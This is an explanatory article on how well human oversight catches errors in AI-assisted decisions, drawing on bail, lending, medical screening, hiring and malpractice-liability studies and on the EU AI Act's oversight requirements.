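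| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The duties for general-purpose models are an exception to sorting rules by use, because they apply to a model's provider however its customers use it. Providers of the largest models have extra duties.

The high-risk list is cruder than the two cost rules because it reflects how much harm errors in a field could do, but not how often a particular system makes them. A hiring tool that is almost always right falls into the same category as one that is often wrong. However, a company can use the list to find out which requirements apply before it has data on its system's errors, when neither cost rule would be much use.

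Whether the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system depends on its launch date as well as its use. A high-risk system that reaches the market before its deadline generally falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer's hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, while a nearly identical one launched a month later would have to comply.

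## What human oversight catches and what it misses

The EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. But a person who can check, change or stop a system may still miss its errors, or replace its right answers with wrong ones. How well oversight works depends partly on which cases reach the reviewer, what the reviewer sees, and whether the decision has already taken effect.

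### Four ways to arrange a review

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications.

If a loan officer makes each decision with the AI's advice, the officer sees the whole application and the recommendation before anything happens to the applicant, and so has a chance to catch any error that the application reveals. Plausible but wrong advice can still get through. The bank could ask officers to record their own view before seeing the advice, as the physicians who used CORA did. That takes longer, but it lets officers compare the two.

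Alternatively, the AI could make the decision and write the letter, and the officer could approve each letter before it goes out. The officer then sees a finished letter and may not go back to the application. A misspelled name is easy to catch, but an omission is not, because a letter that ignores the applicant's second income reads as smoothly as one that counts it. The lawyers who filed six invented citations had a similar problem, since a citation can look correct even if the case doesn't exist.

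The bank could also call the officer only for flagged cases, such as those where the AI reports low confidence, and send out the other decisions unreviewed. If s is the share of the AI's errors that get a flag, and r is the share of those that the officer corrects, then:

share of errors corrected = s × r

If the system flags half of its errors and the officer corrects 80% of those, review corrects 40% of all errors. Even a perfect officer would correct only half. Errors that the AI makes confidently, like those ChatGPT Health made in the triage study, go uncorrected.

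Finally, an auditor could examine a sample of decisions months later, too late to prevent the harm, though the bank may be able to reverse some decisions. But the auditor sees many cases together and can notice patterns that no single application would show, for example that the bank refuses women more often than men with similar finances. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a medical example, a sepsis model already in use at hospitals. Routine use had not revealed that the model separated patients with and without sepsis poorly, but an outside evaluation found that it scored only 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

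Auditors need large samples to find rare errors. If a share q of decisions has a certain fault, the chance that a random sample of n decisions includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1 in every 500 of a bank's loan decisions, an auditor who checks a sample of 100 has only an 18% chance of seeing a faulty one. The auditor would need to check about 1,500 decisions to raise that chance to 95%. Even a huge sample would not show whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid a loan.

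### Judges who overrode a bail algorithm

Courts have the same problem with people they detain before trial, because nobody sees how those people would have behaved if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, estimated this by studying bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. A risk-scoring algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it and often did.

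A strict judge can have a low rate of misconduct among released defendants because they release few people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the algorithm would release the 80% with the lowest risk scores. But the judge had detained some of those people, so the researchers had no data on how they would have behaved if released.

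To fill the gap, the researchers compared judges, who had similar mixes of defendants because the court assigned cases almost at random. The most lenient judges released nearly all of the low-scoring defendants, so their records came close to showing what would happen if everyone in that group went free. The researchers then extended the trend across judges to the point where nobody was detained.

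Suppose that, within the low-scoring 80%, judges who release 85% see misconduct among 12% of those released, while judges who release 95% see it among 14%. Extending that trend to a 100% release rate gives 15% misconduct. If a judge who released 80% of all defendants had a misconduct rate of 17%, that judge did 2 percentage points worse than the algorithm would have done. The researchers repeated the calculation for many different risk-score cutoffs and allowed for chance in each judge's record.

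In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

These estimates depend on extending the trend correctly. The researchers got similar results when they analyzed missed court dates and new crimes separately, and when they used other methods, including one that stopped the trend at the most lenient judge and calculated a range for the remaining defendants. The method counts only misconduct, so an override made out of mercy could look like a mistake, though the law there allowed judges to consider a defendant's circumstances only if they were relevant to the risk of misconduct.

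The judge in the Wisconsin trial did better than the recommendations under some weightings of the two errors, but may have done so only by being more lenient. Angelova and colleagues removed that advantage by matching release rates, so they tested only whether judges picked the right people to release.

The successful 10% would have been hard to identify in advance. They were similar to their colleagues in demographics, political affiliation, years of experience and average leniency, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

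The difference seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges put much more weight on a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others put much more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and set monetary bail more often. The successful ones were more likely to require treatment or counselling.

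The less successful judges also overreacted to other people's cases. After hearing about a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct. Angelova and colleagues regard this evidence about the judges' reasoning as suggestive, but conclude that no single oversight rule will suit every judge. A court that tracked the results of each judge's overrides could give more discretion to the judges who use it well.

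### What people override when they see more

An experiment can avoid missing outcomes by using cases with known answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or too expensive. All had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professionals. For each of 16 listings, they saw advice from GPT-5.1, a language model. Three automotive experts had set the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

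Participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of cases. They replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 20.8% of all cases, about two thirds of the overrides, and corrected a wrong answer in the other 9.7%. They were still a little better than chance at choosing which advice to reject, since they rejected 39% of the wrong advice and about 28% of the right advice. Their average accuracy was 63.9%, compared with about 60% for random overrides at the same rate and 75% for always following the AI.

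The researchers tested whether showing more of the AI's work would help. Some participants saw two extra assessments, one based only on the photographs and the other only on details such as mileage and age. Some saw written explanations, and some saw both the assessments and the explanations. The percentages in the first two columns are rounded.

| Display | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
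|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose with the fullest display because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. They did not get better at catching its errors. If the AI had been wrong more often than its users, the same display would probably have lowered accuracy.

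The separate assessments had their effect when they agreed with each other. On those listings, participants who saw them rejected 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for those who did not see them. The researchers made the advice right equally often whether the two assessments agreed or not, so agreement was no evidence of accuracy. Participants could not have known this, but the assessments all came from the same model and could share its mistakes, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

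When the assessments disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference to how often people rejected wrong advice. Disagreement might be a useful sign of error in a real product, but participants in this experiment got no feedback and nobody told them what disagreement meant.

### A warning about the advice itself

People may need a signal of whether a particular answer is likely to be wrong, rather than more detail about how the AI reached it. Qazi and colleagues tested such a signal with 72 AI-trained physicians. As in their earlier trial with planted errors, the physicians were given six written cases with optional advice, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. In this trial, every physician received serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

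One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The researchers added the reminder and the traffic light together, so the trial cannot show which helped. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, because it differed between right and wrong recommendations, while the reminder gave physicians no way to tell them apart. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the gain there was about 15 points. The average could also hide some harm on the other three cases, if a poor rating made physicians doubt a sound recommendation.

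The warnings may work less well in a hospital. Half of the recommendations in the trial contained planted errors, so the traffic light had many errors to flag. A second model can probably spot a planted error more easily than a mistake that many models tend to make. When all three rating models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong answer, which could be worse than seeing no light.

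### One radiologist or two

A rating can also determine how many people review a case. In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI first rated each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to two radiologists without AI. The final results in the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and the detection rates come from an earlier analysis.

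| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

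Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The researchers had decided in advance to treat the AI system as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in these cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the system narrowly met this standard. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the 12% reduction clinically relevant, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes an 18% increase.

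The higher sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Adding the first two rows gives about 8.0 known cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without it. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, so, apart from chance, the extra cancers would otherwise have been found later or never. Finding a tumour early can save a life if it is dangerous, but leads to needless treatment if it would never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure deaths or such overdiagnosis.

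The AI score also fails to flag many of the cancers that screening misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in Norwegian data, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave the top score to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, just one radiologist would have read the scans for the rest, though some of those tumours were probably not yet visible. A newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found (93.5%, up from 87.1%) but to no more of the interval cancers (44.5%).

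Screening programmes can also use the AI as an independent third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read every examination without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the examination went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything. The AI could not influence anyone's first reading, but two people still had to read every examination, so the programme lost the main saving in MASAI.

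MASAI's result may depend on its radiologists, whose moderate to high experience probably helped them resist wrong suggestions. Long use of AI could also weaken the skills that reviewers need. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a colonoscopy study that looked at procedures done without AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so something other than AI use may have caused the fall.

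### Overseers with preferences of their own

Radiologists share a screening programme's goal of finding cancer, but a recruiter may prefer applicants of a certain sex or nationality. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. In the study, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan.

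The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who did well. Some professionals had no AI. Others had a "generic" AI, a simple predictive model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

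Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed who was chosen. Participants favoured women without AI and men with the generic AI, while the gender gap disappeared with the fair AI. The fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it. The overseers therefore let through some of the AI's bias and added their own. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

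Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, so the payments gave them a reason to follow it whether or not it was fair. The generic AI was also more accurate in the researchers' tests, so avoiding discrimination meant losing some accuracy. Employers can create the same conflict. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing the overrides themselves and monitoring who is eventually chosen, which an organisation can do only by looking at many decisions together.

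### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed tools

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies. Some ban decisions based solely on automated processing, some require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful".

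All three kinds of policy assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that the evidence suggests they cannot, because people don't reliably judge an algorithm's quality or notice its errors. A government agency can still answer objections to a faulty algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. This gives the public a false sense of security, leaves the faults in place, and can shift the blame for a bad decision from the agency and the vendor to the official who approved it. According to the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025), Green has also cited overseers' tight schedules as a reason oversight fails.

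Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the plan, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The bail study is a partial reply, since 10% of the judges improved on the algorithm. This shows that people can improve on an algorithm's decisions, at least when they know relevant facts that it lacks. But a policy that gives every judge the same discretion also gives it to the 90% who did worse. The finding therefore supports oversight by people who have shown they are good at it, which is close to what Green asks agencies to prove.

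The bail study also complicates Green's argument. He worries mainly that human oversight helps justify the use of bad algorithms, but in that city the algorithm predicted misconduct better than most of the judges overseeing it. Removing the judges' discretion would have reduced misconduct, but it would not have settled whether a court should detain people based on a prediction. Green would put that question to the public before the algorithm came into use.

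There are reasons to involve a person besides accuracy. *Better together*, an article about oversight in the EU AI Act, includes accountability and empathy in its account of fairness. A defendant may value a hearing before someone who can listen and give reasons, even if that person predicts no better than the algorithm. None of the experiments here measured that benefit. It would be a reason to keep a judge involved, but it would not be evidence that the judge catches the algorithm's errors.

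### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 4 of the EU AI Act concerns AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and understand its risks. It applies to providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their work, whether or not the systems are high-risk. Originally, both had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), softened this duty in July 2026, and they must now take measures to support the development of that literacy. They should still consider what their staff already know, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

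Article 14 mainly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The system must allow overseers to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration and border control.

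Article 26 requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An auditor could use the logs to look for patterns that are not visible in any single case.

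Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not yet apply to most high-risk uses, because the Omnibus postponed them until at least December 2027. A European bank that uses AI to assess loan applicants must already support its staff's AI literacy, but the Act does not yet require it to assign trained overseers. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

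Awareness of automation bias may not protect people much. Training did not stop planted errors from misleading the physicians in Pakistan, and a warning did not make the recruiters and bankers any warier of the discriminatory AI than of the fair one. Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A bank could test its own overseers by slipping applications with known errors into their ordinary work and counting how many they corrected and how many sound decisions they wrongly changed.

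## How blame and legal liability change decisions and verdicts

People who oversee an AI system may be held responsible for a decision that harms someone, and the prospect of blame can change what they decide. If a case reaches court, jurors may judge the same mistake more or less harshly depending on what the AI advised.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

A risk-scoring algorithm can give a judge a prediction, such as "moderate risk", and a recommendation, such as release. Courts often introduce both at once, which makes it hard to tell which one changes decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies an exception in Kentucky, where judges already had access to predictions when the state added recommendations in June 2011.

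The algorithm was a checklist of 12 questions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists them with their points. A pending case, for example, added 7 points to a total that could reach 24. Scores up to 13 meant low or moderate risk, and higher scores meant high risk. A court officer described each case to a judge by phone and could mention the risk level, but not the score. The judge decided within a few minutes.

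From 8 June 2011, a new law recommended "lenient bail", meaning release without a money requirement, for all defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk". High-risk defendants got no recommendation. Following the recommendations would have been a large change, because they covered 90% of cases and judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. A cut-off of about 4 points, instead of 14, would have matched what judges were already doing.

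Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring did not change. The rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, but there was no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

She then looked at cases close to the cut-off. Defendants with 13 and 14 points have nearly the same predicted risk, but only those with 13 got a recommendation. Those with 14 were also labeled "high risk" and were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both of these differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap in lenient bail rates from the later one. The gap grew from 6.5 percentage points before the law to 12.7 after it. That increase of 6.2 percentage points is about 40% of the 16% rate among defendants with 14 points.

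Part of that increase could come from new information, because the law also required that judges be told the risk level. To estimate how often judges were already told it, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The rate of lenient bail differed by 7.9 points across that boundary before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, or an increase of 30% to 40%. Albright gave the increase as 50% in a March 2024 draft, as does McKay's article, and it is 40% in another draft.

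The rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 points, from 66%, even among defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors. A judge could see at once that these defendants were low-risk, so the label would have given the judge almost no new information.

### Why blame might explain the change

Albright concludes that the recommendations changed the consequences judges faced for a mistake, because a recommendation that only conveyed a prediction would not change the decisions of a judge who already knew the risk level. Judges risk public blame mainly for releases that go wrong, and after the law they could point out that the legislature had recommended those releases.

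The results fit this account but do not show that blame was the cause, because Albright did not measure blame or judges' fear of it. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they had a duty to respect the legislature's wishes, or because agreeing was slightly easier than giving a reason for disagreeing. Albright's abstract on the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis website refers more broadly to "changing the cost of certain decisions", which could cover these explanations too. Researchers could test the blame explanation by checking whether recommendations have more effect on judges who will soon face an election.

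The results may also depend on who makes the recommendation. A judge can probably shift more blame to a state legislature than to a software company. Albright cites Hausman's study of US immigration detention, where releases fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release. The drop is consistent with the Kentucky result, but the authorities changed the algorithm's predictions at the same time.

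### How a recommendation moves the threshold

A simplified version of Albright's model shows how blame could change a decision without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. Let p be the probability that a released defendant misses court or is arrested again. Let B be the benefit to the judge of releasing a defendant instead of detaining them, and K the personal cost to the judge if the release goes wrong. The judge releases the defendant when p × K is less than B, or:

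p < B / K

With B = 1 and K = 5, the judge releases anyone whose risk is below 20%. A recommendation to release reduces the judge's share of the blame by an amount s, so the rule becomes:

p < B / (K − s)

If s = 1.5, the threshold is 1 / 3.5, or about 29%. Defendants with a risk between 20% and 29% now go free, although the judge considers them just as risky as before.

The same protection matters less to a judge who has more to lose. With K = 20, it raises the threshold only from 5% to about 5.4%. A recommendation to detain could do the opposite by making a release that goes wrong more embarrassing. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

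This rule counts every detention equally against the judge, because nobody can tell which ones were needless. The earlier rule for acting on a warning, C1 / (C1 + C2), counts detention as a harm only if the defendant would have stayed out of trouble. The simple version of the judge's rule also assumes that money bail always leads to detention. If only half of those who receive it stay in jail, setting bail counts half as much against the judge on average, and the release threshold falls from 20% to 10%.

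Whether the shift is an improvement depends on how harmful a bad outcome is to everyone else, compared with a detention. If it is 3.5 times as harmful, the judge was too strict before, and the recommendation corrects this. If it is 5 times as harmful, the judge now releases people who should stay in jail. Albright studied bail decisions, not what defendants did afterwards, so we can't tell from her results which was true in Kentucky.

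### When rejecting advice has a cost of its own

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) treats a recommendation as a default. In its model, a mistake carries an extra penalty for the decision-maker if it went against the recommendation. That penalty might come from an audit or public criticism, or from the tendency to feel a loss more strongly after departing from a reference point.

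C1 is the loss from detaining someone needlessly, C2 is the loss from a release that goes wrong, and D is the extra loss from making either mistake against advice. The table uses C1 = 1, C2 = 4 and D = 1.

| Advice | Release if the risk is no higher than | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | C1 / (C1 + C2) | 20% |
| Release | (C1 + D) / (C1 + C2 + D) | 33% |
| Detain | C1 / (C1 + C2 + D) | 17% |

The advice also gives the judge information, so the risk in the table is the judge's estimate after taking the advice into account. Suppose the algorithm recommends detention, but the judge has learned in court that the defendant has a steady job, and puts the risk at 18%. Based on the harm alone, the defendant should go free, but the judge detains them because 18% is above the 17% threshold. What the judge learned in court doesn't change the outcome.

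McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this loss can outweigh the value of the information, so that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none. The harm is greatest in uncertain cases, because a judge who is sure of the right decision doesn't fear making a mistake and can safely ignore the advice.

They suggest two remedies. The designer can make the algorithm give a recommendation less often if people are afraid to reject it, or have it answer "don't know" when it is uncertain. The second remedy gives people less information but lets them use their own knowledge freely when it is most likely to matter. To apply either remedy well, a designer would need to know how much people fear going against the advice, which is hard to measure.

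Their basic model assumes that the designer and the judge weigh the two mistakes the same way as each other until the judge receives the advice, so any shift in the judge's threshold is a distortion. Kentucky's legislature apparently disagreed with its judges from the start and wanted the shift. Pressure to comply with the advice can therefore be the purpose of a policy, even though it would be a flaw in a court where the designer and the judge already agreed.

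### Verdicts on a missed brain bleed

An experiment led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, suggests that doctors have some reason to worry about rejecting AI advice. In the experiment, 1,334 ordinary adults acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. One involved a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and the other a radiologist who had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after a delay in treatment. The researchers varied what participants read about an AI system that had examined the same images. These are the results for the brain bleed.

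| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, with its error rate stated | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but the share siding with the patient was about 18 percentage points higher when the AI had correctly flagged the problem. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". The penalty may be fair, because a warning is a good reason to look again, and a radiologist who misses a bleed after a warning may have been less careful than one who misses it without a warning. How much less careful depends on how often such warnings are right.

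Suppose 10 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI flags 9 of those 10 along with 99 of the 990 clear scans. Only 9 of its 108 flags, about 8%, are correct. A radiologist who dismisses a flag is therefore usually right, but patients sue only over the dismissals that were wrong. Jurors who hear about one correct flag but not the 99 false ones will probably overestimate how strong the warning was.

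The table uses a different error rate, the false omission rate, which is the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. In the invented example, the AI clears 892 scans and is wrong about one of them, a rate of roughly 0.1%. Jurors who hear a low rate could conclude that a bleed the AI missed must have been hard to see.

Another explanation, from Bernstein, is that people think of AI as "magic" until they learn that it makes errors, and then sympathise more with radiologists who contradict it. That could explain leniency towards a radiologist who rejected a correct flag, but it fits the fall from 50% to 33% less well, because in that version the radiologist agreed with the AI.

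### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

In the same team's 2026 experiment, about 75% of jurors sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's correct flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The counts in the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, give a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33 percentage points for the difference.

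AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) states the result backwards in an early sentence but reports the counts correctly. It adds that the figure for two readings nearly matched the team's earlier figure for cases without AI. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's output seems to remove most of the penalty for contradicting a correct AI, though this compares two experiments with different participants.

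The second radiologist read the scan twice instead of once and also formed an opinion before the AI could influence it. A third group, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag, would show which of these differences mattered to jurors. The radiologist who read the scan once rejected the AI's finding, so jurors more likely thought that one reading was too little after a warning. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* instead suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine.

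Bernstein and colleagues expect that a first reading without AI would also make radiologists more accurate by reducing automation bias, though it would take extra time. But in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered before they saw the AI's advice and still gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong.

### Following advice that departs from standard care

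Some legal scholars have feared that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI advice when it differs from standard treatment. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the United States, where lay jurors decide such cases, and in Germany, where a court-appointed medical expert's opinion often decides them. The study repeated a 2020 American experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and extended it to German physicians and members of the German public.

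Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose condition worsened after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her physician had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful physician could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli and colleagues found that people thought it more reasonable to accept an AI's recommendation for standard care than to reject it. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, people judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. But a physician who rejects the advice also gives a different dose, so these comparisons mix the effect of rejecting the advice with the effect of the dose. The table separates the two by sorting the same average ratings by the dose the patient received.

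| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The article prints the German physicians' third rating as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

Among the American public, agreement with the AI added 0.42 points regardless of the dose given, and choosing the standard dose added 0.29 points regardless of the AI's advice. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, a physician could follow either the AI or standard practice but not both, which explains why accepting and rejecting the recommendation scored nearly the same. German physicians judged a non-standard dose much more favorably when the AI had recommended it, but the recommendation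 made little difference to the German public.

All the averages were above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to find even the least popular decision reasonable, and a half-point difference might change few verdicts. The researchers also excluded about 43% of participants for not finishing or failing attention checks, and tested only one medical scenario. The results are evidence against the fear that the law punishes doctors for following unusual AI advice, but they do not show how a court would rule.

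### Defensive agreement

Doctors sometimes order needless tests to protect themselves from lawsuits, and they could agree with an AI for the same reason. The threshold formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a radiologist working without AI calls a scan clear when the chance of a bleed is below 2%, and the radiologist's personal loss from a missed bleed is proportional to the share of mock jurors who side with the patient. An AI flag raises that share from 56% to 75%, which would lower the radiologist's threshold to about 1.5%. More patients with healthy brains would then have further scans.

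An all-clear from the AI has the opposite effect. If the share of jurors siding with the patient falls to 33%, as it did when they heard the AI's error rate, the threshold rises to about 3.4%. The radiologist then has less reason to search hard for a bleed that the AI missed, even though catching those bleeds is where a human reader could add most. Telling jurors the error rate may make verdicts fairer but weaken the radiologist's incentive to search.

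These figures are only illustrative because most malpractice cases settle out of court, according to Penn State, and the mock-juror experiments did not observe radiologists at work. Tacconelli and colleagues think liability affects doctors mainly indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. An insurer that asked radiologists to justify each rejected flag, but never an accepted one, would create the extra penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

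Pressure to agree can also improve decisions when people are too reluctant to accept good advice, as the dermatology physicians were. But the pressure is the same whether the advice is right or wrong, so it cannot make anyone better at telling right advice from wrong.

### Which kind of accountability makes people check

Accountability can also make people examine a machine's output more closely. Much of the early research used simulated flight. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but the other instruments were always right.

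The aid did not report 6 of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of these, compared with 0.2 among students without it. Missing a problem because the machine did not report it is called an omission error. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.9 times on average. Following a wrong instruction is called a commission error. Students with the aid still performed better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, because the aid was usually right.

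In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether students made fewer of these errors if they had to answer for their work. Students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for a narrower part of the task, such as speed. Holding radiologists to account mainly for how many scans they read in a day therefore probably won't make them check the AI more carefully.

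Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots in a flight simulator had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only after the experiment. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so a hospital could not count on the same result from telling staff that they are responsible.

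*AI oversight and human mistakes* (Almog and colleagues, 2024) provides newer evidence from tennis, where tournaments began letting players challenge an umpire's call with Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking system that could publicly overrule the umpire. The study found that umpires then made fewer mistakes overall but became more inclined to call balls in. Public correction seems to have made them more careful and changed which mistake they would rather risk. The umpires made their calls before they saw the machine's answer, so the study did not test automation bias.

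Legal liability is a poor match for the accountability that worked with the students, who had to answer for their overall accuracy. A court hears only about errors that harmed someone and came to light. A hospital could come closer to the students' conditions by reviewing a random sample of scans, including those on which the radiologist and the AI agreed. It would then find needless follow-up tests and problems that both missed, as well as AI flags that the radiologist wrongly rejected. Paying people for right answers has not reliably made them better at judging advice, so a hospital would need to test whether such reviews improve that judgment.

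### Blame and the nearest human

Kentucky's judges apparently escaped some blame by following a recommendation, but Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes cases in which a person took the blame for a system they barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish developed the idea from several well-known accidents and their media coverage, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of an Air France airliner in 2009.

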